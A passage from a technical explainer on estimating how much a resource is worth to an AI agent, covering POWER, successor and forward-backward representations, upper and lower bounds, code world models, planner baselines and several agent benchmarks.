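Most of these shortcuts also work only for certain goals. If every state has its own random reward, some goals will reward holding the seventh credit but not the eighth, or having one particular combination of unfinished projects. The credits are then no longer interchangeable, and the projects can't be solved separately. A task such as sorting the invoices, however, requires a certain number of credits, regardless of which ones.

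## Estimating the value of many goals in large worlds

When a world has too many states for a table, a program can train a neural network to estimate values from experience. Training a separate network for each of thousands of goals would take far too long, but the rules of the world are the same for every goal, so a program can learn them once and reuse them. This is the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without any reward, then receives a goal and must pursue it without further training.

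### Counting visits instead of rewards

The oldest method, which Peter Dayan published in 1993, records where a policy goes. For a fixed policy π, the successor representation $M^\pi(s,s^+)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s^+$ after starting in $s$, with each visit multiplied by γ for every step of delay. The policy's value for any goal is then a sum:

$$V^\pi_R(s)=\sum_{s^+}M^\pi(s,s^+)\,R(s^+)$$

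In the left room, for example, an agent that starts in the lower state and alternates between the two states makes 5.26 discounted visits to the lower state and 4.74 to the upper one at γ = 0.9. If the goal gives a reward of 0.3 in the lower state and 0.8 in the upper, this policy is worth 5.26 × 0.3 + 4.74 × 0.8 = 5.37. An agent that stays in the lower state makes 10 discounted visits to it, so that policy is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. For any goal, one of these two policies is optimal, so the two lists of visits are enough to find the lower state's optimal value.

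A large world has too many states to list. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe how later methods get around this. Successor features replace visits to states with running totals of a few chosen quantities, called features. If a goal is a weighted sum of the features φ, with weights $w$, then

$$Q^\pi_R(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w,$$

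where $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect after taking action $a$. The product on the right is an inner product: multiply each total by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the features for the invoice job are invoices sorted and credits spent. A policy that draws on the shared pool has expected totals of 40 invoices and 30 credits, and one that leaves the pool alone has expected totals of 35 and 10. If an invoice counts 1 and a credit −0.1, the policies are worth 37 and 34, so drawing on the pool is better. If a credit counts −0.5, they are worth 25 and 30, so leaving the pool alone is better. The break-even weight is −0.25 per credit, and finding it takes no further training.

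With a library of policies, the agent can choose whichever action has the highest value under any of them. If the totals are accurate, it does at least as well as the best single policy in the library. It may still do badly if no policy in the library suits the goal, or if the goal depends on something the features leave out. Universal successor features address the first problem by training one network that takes the goal's feature weights as input and estimates the totals for the policy that suits them, but someone still has to choose the features.

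### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. A full table of visits for a single policy in a world with a billion states would have about $10^{18}$ entries. The method approximates that table with two networks, each of which outputs a list of $d$ numbers. The backward network $B(s^+)$ describes a state as a destination. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ describes where an agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if it then pursues the goal with code $z$. Their inner product approximates the number of discounted visits, divided by how common the destination is in the training data, ρ:

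$$\frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)}{\rho(s^+)}\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)$$

To get a value from this, one multiplies the visits to each state by its reward and adds them up. $F$ doesn't depend on the destination, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is the code for the goal:

$$z_R=\mathbb E_{s^+\sim\rho}\bigl[R(s^+)\,B(s^+)\bigr],\qquad Q_R(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$$

The agent picks the action with the highest $Q_R$. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proved in 2021 that if the first equation holds exactly for every code $z$, the resulting policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out that this result covers only goals defined by adding up rewards along the way. A goal such as visiting all states equally often may require random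 choices that the learned policies never make.

Training needs only a record of states, actions and next states. The networks learn from a variant of the Bellman equation, in which the expected visits from the current state equal the current visit plus γ times the expected visits from the next state.

### From inner products to POWER

A tester could use these networks to estimate POWER. No published study appears to have done so, so the following procedure combines known methods.

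1. Let an agent explore the sandbox without rewards, and train $F$ and $B$ on the record.
2. Draw $N$ goals, $R_1$ to $R_N$, from the goal distribution.
3. For each goal, average $R_i(s^+)B(s^+)$ over a sample of recorded states to get its code $z_i$.
4. In the state of interest, find the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_i)^\top z_i$.
5. Subtract the present state's reward, average over the goals, and rescale:

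$$\widehat{\text{POWER}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max_a F(s,a,z_i)^\top z_i-R_i(s)\Bigr]$$

The formula applies when the visit count includes the current state. Some versions of the method start counting at the next state. For those, the tester skips the subtraction and multiplies by $1-\gamma$ alone.

After training, each extra goal requires little more than computing one code and one inner product per action, whereas value iteration must solve the whole environment again. The same networks also give $W_R$, the value of a resource for a single goal, as the difference between two of their action values.

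This procedure works badly when each state's reward is random and independent of the others. Step 3 estimates a goal's code from a sample of states, perhaps a few thousand out of billions, and that sample would contain no information about the rewards of the remaining states. The procedure works better with a list of realistic tasks, because those goals depend on recognisable properties of a state, such as how many invoices the agent has sorted.

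### What zero-shot training maximises

Experimenters usually score a zero-shot method by its average return over a set of test goals, but train it on some other objective because they don't know the test goals in advance. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows how to train for the average itself, given a prior β over goals. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb E_{R\sim\beta}\;\mathbb E_{s_0}\Bigl[V_R^{\pi_{\Phi(R)}}(s_0)\Bigr],$$

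where $\Phi(R)$ is the code for goal $R$, $\pi_{\Phi(R)}$ is the policy the agent follows when it receives that code, and $s_0$ is a random starting state. The zero-shot loss is this quantity with a minus sign.

If the code could be as long as the goal itself, the agent could keep an optimal policy for every goal. The quantity would then equal average optimal value under the goal distribution β, averaged over starting states. A real code is short, so some goals have to share a code, and therefore a policy. Ollivier proves that the best shared policy is an optimal policy for the average of the goals that share the code. With shared codes, the quantity can't exceed average optimal value and is usually lower.

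The room with four boxes shows how sharing a code between goals affects the value of a resource. Suppose the caretaker removes the key after turn 1, and the code shows only whether the target is locked or unlocked. An agent with the key tries one box of the right kind and then the other, so it gets (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 on average, counted from turn 2. An agent without the key gets 0.95 for an unlocked target and nothing for a locked one, or 0.475 on average. The key's measured value on turn 1 is therefore 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.475), or about 0.43, instead of 0.45. If all four goals share one code, it falls to about 0.35.

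Ollivier derives training methods for several priors. In one, called white noise, every state has an independent random reward, much as in Turner and colleagues' worked example. In another, neighbouring states have similar rewards, and in others, one or a few randomly chosen states have rewards. Successor features implicitly rely on the white-noise prior.

White noise can produce very narrow features. If the agent can go anywhere and stay there, γ is close to 1, and the code is a single number, the best policy compares the rewards of only two particular states and goes to the better one. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this policy would average 2/3 per step, while the true POWER with a hundred states to choose from would be about 0.99. Making the rewards smoother doesn't remove the problem. Ollivier suggests mixing several priors, but the analysis is theoretical and leaves open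 how much that would help.

### Results and failures

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) found in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs lists with at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. A maze with 104 states and four actions needs at least 416 numbers, and no finite list is long enough for a world with continuous positions. With shorter lists, the error in optimal value is arbitrarily large for some goals. This rules out a guarantee for all goals, though the errors may not be large for the goals a tester chooses.

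They also found that training may not converge, because $F$ describes where the policy goes while the policy depends on $F$. Their simpler variant learns where the fixed policy that collected the data goes, then improves on that policy once for each goal. It did 24% better on average across ten simulated control domains, two of which used images. However, one step of improvement doesn't make a policy optimal. The 24% figure also compares two all-purpose methods, so it doesn't show how close either comes to an agent trained for a single goal. A tester can check this by training separate agents for a few goals on the list and comparing their returns with the zero-shot agent's. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach found that their policies are an efficient starting point for such training.

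Di Ventura and colleagues measured the errors exactly in a world small enough to allow it, a grid of four connected rooms with 104 states. Universal successor features represented the goals with some error, which disappeared as the lists grew longer. Forward-backward representations had no such error, but their largest source of error was describing the visits inaccurately. Longer lists reduced this error but made the networks harder to fit. The total error was similar for all the methods.

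Networks make cruder mistakes in larger simulations. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) examined the visit counts that forward-backward networks learned for a simulated walking robot. Many of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a count, and others were enormous. One cause was that the policy favoured actions missing from the training data, whose values the networks had overestimated. Keeping the policy closer to recorded behaviour and using more expressive networks brought the estimates mostly into a plausible range. The improved method did best or nearly best on two standard sets of tasks, one with simulated robot bodies and one in a simulated kitchen.

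The method has also been used on physical robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation without prior recordings of movement, then ran the policies on the real machine without further training. Their first attempts failed because the behaviour the robot explored became less varied as training went on. They fixed this by steering it toward states it had rarely visited.

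For a tester, poor exploration may be the most serious of these failures. If the exploring agent hardly ever finds the password or buys the licence, the networks have almost no data on what happens afterwards, so their estimate of the resource's value is close to a guess. The tester should give the agent the resource at the start of some exploration runs.

### POWER for imperfect agents

A learned policy that falls short of the optimum can still answer a different question, namely what a state is worth to an agent with that policy's abilities. Turner and colleagues answer it in their Appendix C with the version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. If pol(R, γ) is that policy for goal $R$, then for γ below 1 the measure is

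$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s')\Bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the policy's first action, and the average also covers chance in that first step. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

Their example has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the starting state, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both final states on the left, but on the right it will almost certainly find only the fifth.

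| What the agent knows | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

The figures are for uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient agent. An agent with partial knowledge gains more POWER by going left, while one with full knowledge gains more by going right. A tester who computed optimal values would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent with partial knowledge had passed up power by going left, the side where it could do more.

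The pol in the formula has to describe the agent under test. A forward-backward network has different abilities from a language model, so a resource that one can't use may be valuable to the other.

### Which way the errors point

A tester who instead wants the optimal worth of a resource needs to know which way each estimate can err. A learned policy's true average return in the sandbox can't exceed the optimal value, so its measured return estimates a lower bound. The network's own prediction, $F^\top z$, can be too high or too low, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

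Choosing the highest of several noisy predictions biases the result upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 11 three quarters of the time and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 11. A worthless resource that gives the agent eight more equally good actions would therefore appear to be worth about 0.5. Averaging over more goals doesn't help, because the bias is upward for each of them. A tester can avoid the bias by choosing the policy using one set of runs and measuring its return in fresh ones.

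Subtracting one lower bound from another can mislead, even when both are accurate. For example, an agent running a simulated shop might be able to make a profit of at most 64 for the season if it buys a delivery van, after paying for it, and at most 57 if it doesn't, so buying the van is worth 7. But planning routes is hard to learn, so the best policy found with the van makes only 54, while the best one found without it makes 56. The difference between these lower bounds is −2, which makes the van look like a bad purchase.

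### A test that survives these errors

To show that the van pays, a tester can compare a lower bound with it to an upper bound without it. Suppose longer training finds a policy that buys the van and makes 62, and the tester can prove that no policy without the van makes more than 58. Then

$$V^*_{\text{with}}\;\ge\;62\;>\;58\;\ge\;V^*_{\text{without}}.$$

The van is certainly worth acquiring, and its value is at least 4. This holds however far the learned policy is from the best one, because a better policy would only widen the gap.

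Now suppose the tester can prove only that no policy without the van makes more than 70. The policy found with the van makes 62, which is below that bound, so the tester can't tell whether buying the van raises profit. The best possible profits with and without the van might be 64 and 57, as before, or 63 and 69, in which case buying it would lose 6. The tester has to find a better policy with the van or prove a tighter bound without it.

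The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the van's worth:

$$L_{\text{with}}-U_{\text{without}}\;\le\;\text{worth}\;\le\;U_{\text{with}}-L_{\text{without}},$$

where $L$ is the return of the best policy found and $U$ is a proven upper bound. If no policy with the van can make more than 66, its worth is between 62 − 58 = 4 and 66 − 56 = 10. If the right-hand side is negative, the van certainly doesn't pay.

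The tester must also allow for chance. If 62 is the mean of 100 fresh runs with a standard deviation of 10, its standard error is 1, and two standard errors below the mean is still 60. The comparison must match the question. A bound on policies that never buy the van tests whether buying it at some point is better than never buying it. To show that buying it today is better than waiting, the tester needs a bound that also covers policies that buy it tomorrow.

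The tester can get an upper bound by relaxing a constraint. If every plan that worked before still works, the best result can't be lower than it was in the original problem. Turner and colleagues' ceiling on POWER amounts to such a bound, for an agent that can reach any state in one step. In the shop, the tester could assume unlimited shelf space or let the agent serve every customer at once. The relaxed problem must be simple enough to solve exactly, since a learned policy would give only a lower bound on its best result.

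The relaxation shouldn't give the agent a substitute for the resource. If the tester lifts the limit on how many parcels couriers will carry, the agent can deliver any number of parcels without a van, and the bound may be 70. If the tester restores that limit and relaxes something unrelated to deliveries, the bound might fall to 58.

The other way is to give the agent full information. The tester draws a season's worth of random events, such as customers' orders, shows them to the agent in advance, and solves for the best plan. The average value of these plans over many seasons is an upper bound, apart from sampling error, because an agent that knows the future can always ignore it. The bound is loose when foresight is valuable. Suppose the shop must stock either umbrellas or sunglasses before the weather is known, and earns 10 for the right choice and 2 for the wrong one. If rain and sun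 are equally likely, an agent without foresight can average at most 6, but the bound is 10.

The tester applies the test to each goal on a list. Acquiring the resource is worthwhile for at least the share of goals that pass, and the test is inconclusive for the rest.

### World models written as code

A planner needs a program that computes what each action does. Many sandboxes are already programs, but they may be too slow or complicated to plan with, and some settings exist only as a written description. Language models can now write a suitable program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025), a language model turns the rules of a game and some sample play into Python code, and a search algorithm then tries out sequences of moves in that code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, contrasts this with asking the language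 model to predict each next state. Code produces reproducible results, and people can inspect it.

Planning with code can also work far better. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated 12-step work sprint. A planner using checked code scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment, and planned the whole episode in 0.03 seconds. A planner using a language model's predictions took 86 seconds and scored 0, while random actions averaged 3.8. Some of its failures came from replies that the program couldn't read, and it looked only two steps ahead instead of three.

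The main danger is code that passes its checks but leaves something out. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested this with a board game that had a special rule for breaking ties. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. Code without the rule predicted every move correctly in a sample of random games. A planner using it then scored 40% against an opponent that planned with the true rules, when an even match would have given about 50%. If a random game triggers a rule with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ random games all miss it is

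$$(1-p)^N.$$

If a rule comes up in a game with probability $p$ = 2.5%, the chance of never seeing it is 36% after 40 games and 0.6% after 200. If it comes up once in 10,000 games, the chance of not seeing it in 200 games is 98%. Giving the language models more examples of play didn't help them work out the missing rule, although they translated written rules into code correctly.

Rules about resources are often of this rare kind. An agent that acts at random in the shop may almost never save enough for the van, so a check based on random play would not show whether the code handles deliveries properly. For another game, Aguilar Martín replaced one of 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner, and the check then rejected faulty code it had previously accepted. A tester should likewise include runs in which the agent acquires the resource and uses it well.

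Average accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. *Agent2World* (2025) reports results on a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. Programs from different methods predicted next states about equally well in the discrete environments (0.917 and 0.914) but differed in how useful they were for planning.

Code written from an informal description may be wrong in more basic ways. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models' formalisations of nine small games with reference versions. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the checks for running properly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description had ruled out. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the comparison also penalises programs that reasonably describe the game in more detail.

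However, even harmless detail can affect POWER. Of the 107 programs that differed from the reference, 99 had a different number of final states. Like the extra lamp colours, added final states raise POWER under independent random rewards even if they are meaningless. Using a list of realistic tasks instead again reduces the problem. Djaffal and colleagues warn that reachability and empowerment computed from such programs will also change, but they didn't measure by how much.

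Correct code doesn't make planning easy, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, notes that the difficulty of planning still limits this approach.

With the bounds above, a tester can safely use imperfect code for lower bounds but not for upper bounds. If a planner uses the code to find a policy and the tester runs that policy in the real sandbox, the measured return supports a lower bound however many mistakes the code contains. An upper bound computed from the code can be too low. If the code leaves out a profitable way to run the shop without a van, the tester may put the bound for running it that way at 58 when the true optimum is 65, and wrongly conclude from a return of 62 with the van that the van pays.

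## Planner baselines and sandboxes built from solved problems

When a program can solve a sandbox exactly, a tester doesn't have to work with upper and lower bounds. The tester solves the sandbox twice for the agent's stated objective, once with the resource within reach and once after removing every action that could acquire it. The difference is what access to the resource is worth for that objective:

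$$V^*_{\text{allowed}}-V^*_{\text{forbidden}}$$

A planner baseline uses an algorithm as the reference instead of another agent. The simplest version runs the planner twice, once with access to the resource and once without. If the planner sorts every invoice on time with or without the shared pool of cloud credits, the pool is worth nothing for that job. The tester has to remove every route to the credits for the second run, or that run will measure only the extra effort of reaching them another way.

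The difference cannot be negative, because a planner that may take the resource can also leave it. In the room with four boxes, the difference is 0 when the agent's box is unlocked, whereas fetching the key on turn 1 was worth −0.1. When the box is locked, the difference is 0.9 even if the key stays on its hook, whereas fetching the key on turn 1 instead of turn 2 gained only 0.09. So the difference shows whether an agent should acquire the resource at some point during the job, while $W_R$ shows whether it should do so now. If the resource has a price, the planner deducts it, and the break-even cost is the price at which the difference falls to zero.

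### How far ahead a planner has to look

An agent may benefit from acquiring a resource only if it plans several steps ahead. Suppose a job lasts nine steps, and a licence bought on the first step costs 3 and saves 1 on every later step, for a net gain of 8 − 3 = 5. A planner that adds up costs and savings over only $d$ steps, including the present one, calculates a gain of $(d-1)-3$, which is positive only if $d$ is at least 5. With a shorter window, it has no reason to buy the licence, however often it replans.

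Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, ran a series of planners like this on a problem that language model agents face in long conversations, which is choosing what to save in a limited memory. Their small version has six items of one to three units each, room for three units, and nine steps. Each step requires one item. The agent earns the item's value if the item is in memory and receives a penalty if it isn't. Recovering a discarded item takes time and carries a penalty.

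Under steady demand, the chance of a request for each item stays the same. Under shifting demand, most requests are for three items early on and for the other three later, so the best plan makes room for the second group before demand shifts to it. Kang and colleagues solved 40 such problems exactly and compared the optimum with planners that plan only a few steps ahead, replan at each step, and ignore everything after those steps. The table gives the planners' average shortfall from the optimal return.

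| Steps the planner considers | Steady demand | Shifting demand | Shifting demand, costly recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Two | 0% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Four | 0% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| All remaining steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Planning ahead does not improve results under steady demand, so observing an agent save items there does not show how far ahead it plans. When demand shifts, planning two steps ahead instead of one removes more than half of the shortfall, and extending the plan to four steps removes very little more. Eliminating the remaining 12.3% requires planning more than four steps ahead.

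The one-step planner falls further short of the optimum when recovery is costly. Its average return is 4.57 below the optimum in the last column, compared with 2.59 in the middle column. The percentage is lower in the last column because the optimal return there is much worse (−27.03 instead of −11.13).

A tester can run planners that look different numbers of steps ahead, with and without a resource, and record the shortest planning window at which acquiring the resource is worthwhile. If that window is eight steps, an agent that leaves the resource alone may simply not plan that far ahead.

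The reverse inference, that an agent is planning because it saves the right things, is weaker, since the agent may be following a learned habit. Kang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to score items without any planning, and its shortfalls were 10.1% and 5.7%, slightly smaller than the four-step planner's. Its inputs included the current phase of demand and how far that phase had run, so it could learn when to start saving for the next one.

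No exact baseline is available for memory problems of realistic size. Kang and colleagues prove that even choosing the best set of items for a single step is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They treat their percentages as evidence about the structure of the problem and don't expect the same figures at larger scales.

### A machine that competes with slow work

Sometimes a resource saves effort on a job that the agent could finish without it. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents a game of this kind, in which an agent has to open $n$ locked doors. Examining a door drops a shard of one of $T$ types and the key to a randomly chosen door, which may be a key the agent already has. One particular pair of shard types combines into a machine that produces the key to any door the agent uses it on. Examining, combining and using each take one action,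 and picking things up takes none.

Without the machine, the agent keeps examining doors until it has every key. When $k$ keys are missing, an examination finds a new one with probability $k/n$, which takes $n/k$ attempts on average. Adding these up for every $k$ gives $nH_n$, where $H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. The agent then uses each key once, so slow work takes $nH_n+n$ actions on average. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues set the action budget at 1.2 times this figure, rounded down:

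$$B=\lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n+n)\rfloor$$

For ten doors, the budget is 47 actions.

To estimate the other route, they assume that the agent collects every type of shard, tries pairs until one works, and then spends two actions per door, one to make the key and one to use it. Building pays if

$$T H_T+\frac{\binom{T}{2}+1}{2}+2n\;<\;nH_n+n.$$

With ten doors and four shard types, the left side is about 31.8 and the right side about 39.3. By this formula, building is worthwhile with at least four doors for two shard types, six for three types, and eight for four. The thresholds may be lower in practice, because the formula doesn't count keys the agent finds while searching for shards.

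All the vaults in the experiment had nine to eleven doors and two to four shard types, so building was always the better plan. It was also safer, since an agent that only examines doors finishes within the budget about 81% of the time with ten doors, while an agent that builds finishes about 99% of the time with four shard types, even if it has to try all six pairs.

However, this baseline assumes that the agent knows there is a machine to build. The instructions listed combining objects as a possible action but didn't mention a machine, and the objects had random letters for names. Even so, an agent doesn't need much confidence to justify an experiment. Suppose there are two shard types and five of ten keys are missing. Finding them by examining doors takes 22.8 actions on average, while with the machine it would take five. Combining the two shards takes one action, so it's worth trying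 if the agent thinks there is more than about a 6% chance of getting such a machine.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and seven open-weight Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each in 180 games. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often. But Opus, the largest Claude model, built the machine less often than Haiku, the smallest, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion one. The larger models were generally at least as good at gathering the parts and at winning once they had the machine, but they scored lower on recognition, the share of games in which a model built the machine once it held the right parts. The exceptions are the smallest Qwen3.5 model and all three Qwen2.5 models, which built the machine so rarely that the graphs leave them out.

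A second experiment suggests why. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave Qwen models long-division problems and a set of tools with meaningless names, one of which returned the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model found that tool in 29% of trials and the largest in 2%, while overall success rose from 46% to 88%. The largest model solved 157 of 180 problems itself, and in most cases never called a tool.

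That isn't necessarily a failure to see an opportunity, because a tool that always gave the right answer could have raised the largest model's success rate by at most 13 percentage points over working by hand, compared with up to 81 for the smallest model. A planner baseline that ignores what an agent can do unaided would assign the tool the same value for both models.

The largest Qwen3 model is a clearer case of a missed opportunity. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet found the tool in only 6% of trials. When the instructions stated that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the figure rose to 85%, and for the largest Qwen3.5 model it rose from 2% to 60%. Both could search for a tool but seldom did so without a hint that one existed. (The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have made them less likely to consider the tools.)

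### Training or bidding for work

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AI-Work, a simulated job market where language model agents choose in each round between bidding for jobs and training. Skill is therefore a resource that an agent acquires by giving up income. It runs from 0 to 1, and each training session closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so a session raises skill from 0.5 to 0.55 but only from 0.9 to 0.91.

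A simplified version shows how a planner would decide. Suppose an agent's income per round is proportional to its skill $\theta$. Training costs it one round's income, and each later round then brings in more. Compared with bidding in every remaining round, one session pays if

$$\text{rounds left after training}\;>\;\frac{10\,\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

At a skill of 0.5, the agent needs more than 10 further rounds to recover what it gave up by training. At 0.9 it needs more than 90, so in a market of 100 rounds it should almost never train.

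The calculation is much harder in the standard version of AI-Work. Each job pays a flat fee, so skill helps only by improving the agent's public reputation, and reputation helps only if rivals don't offer a better combination of reputation and price. Chiu and colleagues compared eight language models with two fixed rules, specialising in certain tasks and pursuing the highest-paying jobs, but didn't compute an optimal policy.

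The two highest earners, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, trained in only 2.9% and 1.9% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% and earned about 30% less than either. But Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned the least, behind even the two fixed rules, which trained in 21% and 11% of rounds. Since the models also bid very differently, these figures don't show how much training was worthwhile.

Changes in how often a single model trains are easier to interpret. Chiu and colleagues simulated recessions in which jobs became scarce and paid almost nothing, so agents gave up hardly any income by training. GPT-5 agents with a prompt that encouraged strategic reasoning trained in 25.3% of rounds during recessions and 8.9% otherwise. With a more standard prompt, the figures were 14.0% and 2.3%. Both groups trained more often during recessions, as a planner would, but nobody knows whether either trained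 the right amount.

### Workplaces built around a solved problem

To know the right amount in a sandbox as detailed as a workplace, a designer can solve the problem before building anything around it. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, use this order in a system called VHD-Play:

1. A program draws the numbers for a standard mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order when several products share one storeroom.
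2. A solver computes the best possible result and the result of a simple default policy.
3. The program turns the problem into a simulation. Orders change the stock, the storeroom limits what fits, and sales and costs determine the final result.
4. A language model receives all the numbers and a passage from a real document. It writes a workplace story, a database, at least ten tools and instructions for the agent.
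5. Automatic checks reject environments that don't run or don't match the solution.

The agent under test doesn't receive the numbers or the solution. In the stock problem, it can look up prices and a forecast but not the table of true demand. Stock that it buys too early takes up room it may need later, and the agent can't recover a lost sale.

The score places the agent's result $u$ between the default result $u_0$ and the best possible one $u^*$:

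$$r=\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}$$

Results below the default count as 0, and the score can't exceed 1. No language model judges the outcome.

Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments this way, for one to three cents each. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on three kinds of problem and tested it on five. Its average score rose from 0.204 to 0.815. They also presented the same problems in two easier forms.

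| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, with one answer to give | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| A workplace, with the numbers revealed at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| A workplace, with the numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Before training, the model could already solve almost all the problems when they were written out. Nearly all of the drop in score came from having to act step by step, and hiding the numbers lowered the score by only another 0.027. So an agent that fails to acquire something useful in a simulated office may still be able to calculate its worth in a written problem. A written quiz about the resource would not show that the agent can recognise its worth while working in the office.

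Some of the failures resemble those of a short-sighted planner. In one task with a budget for seven periods, the untrained model optimized each period separately, spent 27 of 29 units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1. In another task, both models identified the same leading option, but only the trained one stopped gathering information before the cost outweighed the benefit.

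An agent can score below 1 without making a mistake, because the solver has information that the agent may have to buy or may never get. In the shop choosing between umbrellas and sunglasses, the solver knows the weather and earns 10, while an agent that can only guess averages 6. If the default is to order nothing and earn 0, the agent's average score can't exceed 0.6. If the agent can buy a perfect forecast for 2, it can average at most 8, which gives an average score of 0.8.

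### Adding a resource to the solved problem

Shen and colleagues use the solution only to score agents, but a tester could also use it to value a resource. Under this proposal, the program would solve each problem twice in step 2, with and without the resource, and store the difference along with the other results. The second solution takes little extra computation because the solver runs before the language model writes anything.

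Suppose a van can carry 5 kg and there are three parcels to choose from. One weighs 3 kg and is worth 6, another weighs 3 kg and is worth 5, and the third weighs 2 kg and is worth 3. The best load is worth 9. The resource is extra carrying capacity.

| Capacity | Best load | Worth of the last kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 9 | |
| 6 kg | 11 | 2 |
| 7 kg | 11 | 0 |
| 8 kg | 14 | 3 |

The solver shows that one extra kilogram of capacity is worth 2 if the van starts at 5 kg and nothing if it starts at 6 kg. A person designing this task by hand might easily miss this and assume that more capacity always helps. The language model could describe the same delivery company in both versions and change only the van's starting capacity. The tester would then have two sandboxes that look almost identical but differ in whether an extra kilogram helps.

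The tester would have to subtract the original results, not the scores. An optimal agent scores 1 with or without the resource, because the scale changes depending on whether the agent has it.

The resource would also have to be part of the mathematical problem. If the language model added a tool that let the agent ship parcels without the van, the stored worth would be wrong. Existing checks offer some protection. Shen and colleagues audited environments kept out of training and found that agents' results never fell outside the range the solver had computed. A check for this purpose would also need runs that use the resource well and runs that do without it.

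Resources that provide information need a different calculation. In the umbrella shop, the forecast raises the agent's best average result from 6 to 8 after subtracting its price, so it is worth 2. But the solver earns 10 with or without the forecast, so its calculation would give the forecast a value of zero. It would also give zero for a password to a folder of sales records. To value such a resource, the program must solve the problem from the agent's point of view, averaging over everything the agent doesn't yet know, which is usually much harder.

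The stored worth applies only to the assigned job. For a list of goals, the program would keep the same stock, storeroom and prices and solve again for each one, which is practical as long as the solver can handle each new objective.

### Business simulations without a known optimum

Some simulated businesses are too complicated to solve even once. The model trained on VHD-Play also ran a simulated online business for 365 days, and its average closing balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. That is a large improvement, but nobody knows how much a perfect manager would have made.

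*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has three simulations, in which an agent runs a vending business, works as a freelancer or manages an online platform. The agent has to discover how each economy works. Because no optimum is known, *EcoGym* mostly compares models with one another. For the platform task, it also includes a comparison with three human experts, who averaged 1,404 daily users, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 1,595.

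The best model in such a comparison may still be far from the optimum. In the vending business, Gemini 3 Pro came first with a net worth of about 11,300. When the researchers gave it a memory of past episodes, it reached about 18,900. The maximum is therefore at least two thirds higher than a tester would have assumed by treating the first figure as the best possible result.

Comparing the same agent's results with and without a resource can also mislead, as in the shop where a useful delivery van looked like a bad purchase. Hu, Xia and colleagues varied how many products the vending business could sell. A wider range should raise the highest possible profit, but Gemini 3 Pro made about 14,100 with the smallest range and 11,300 with the largest. The most likely explanation is that the model managed the extra products badly.

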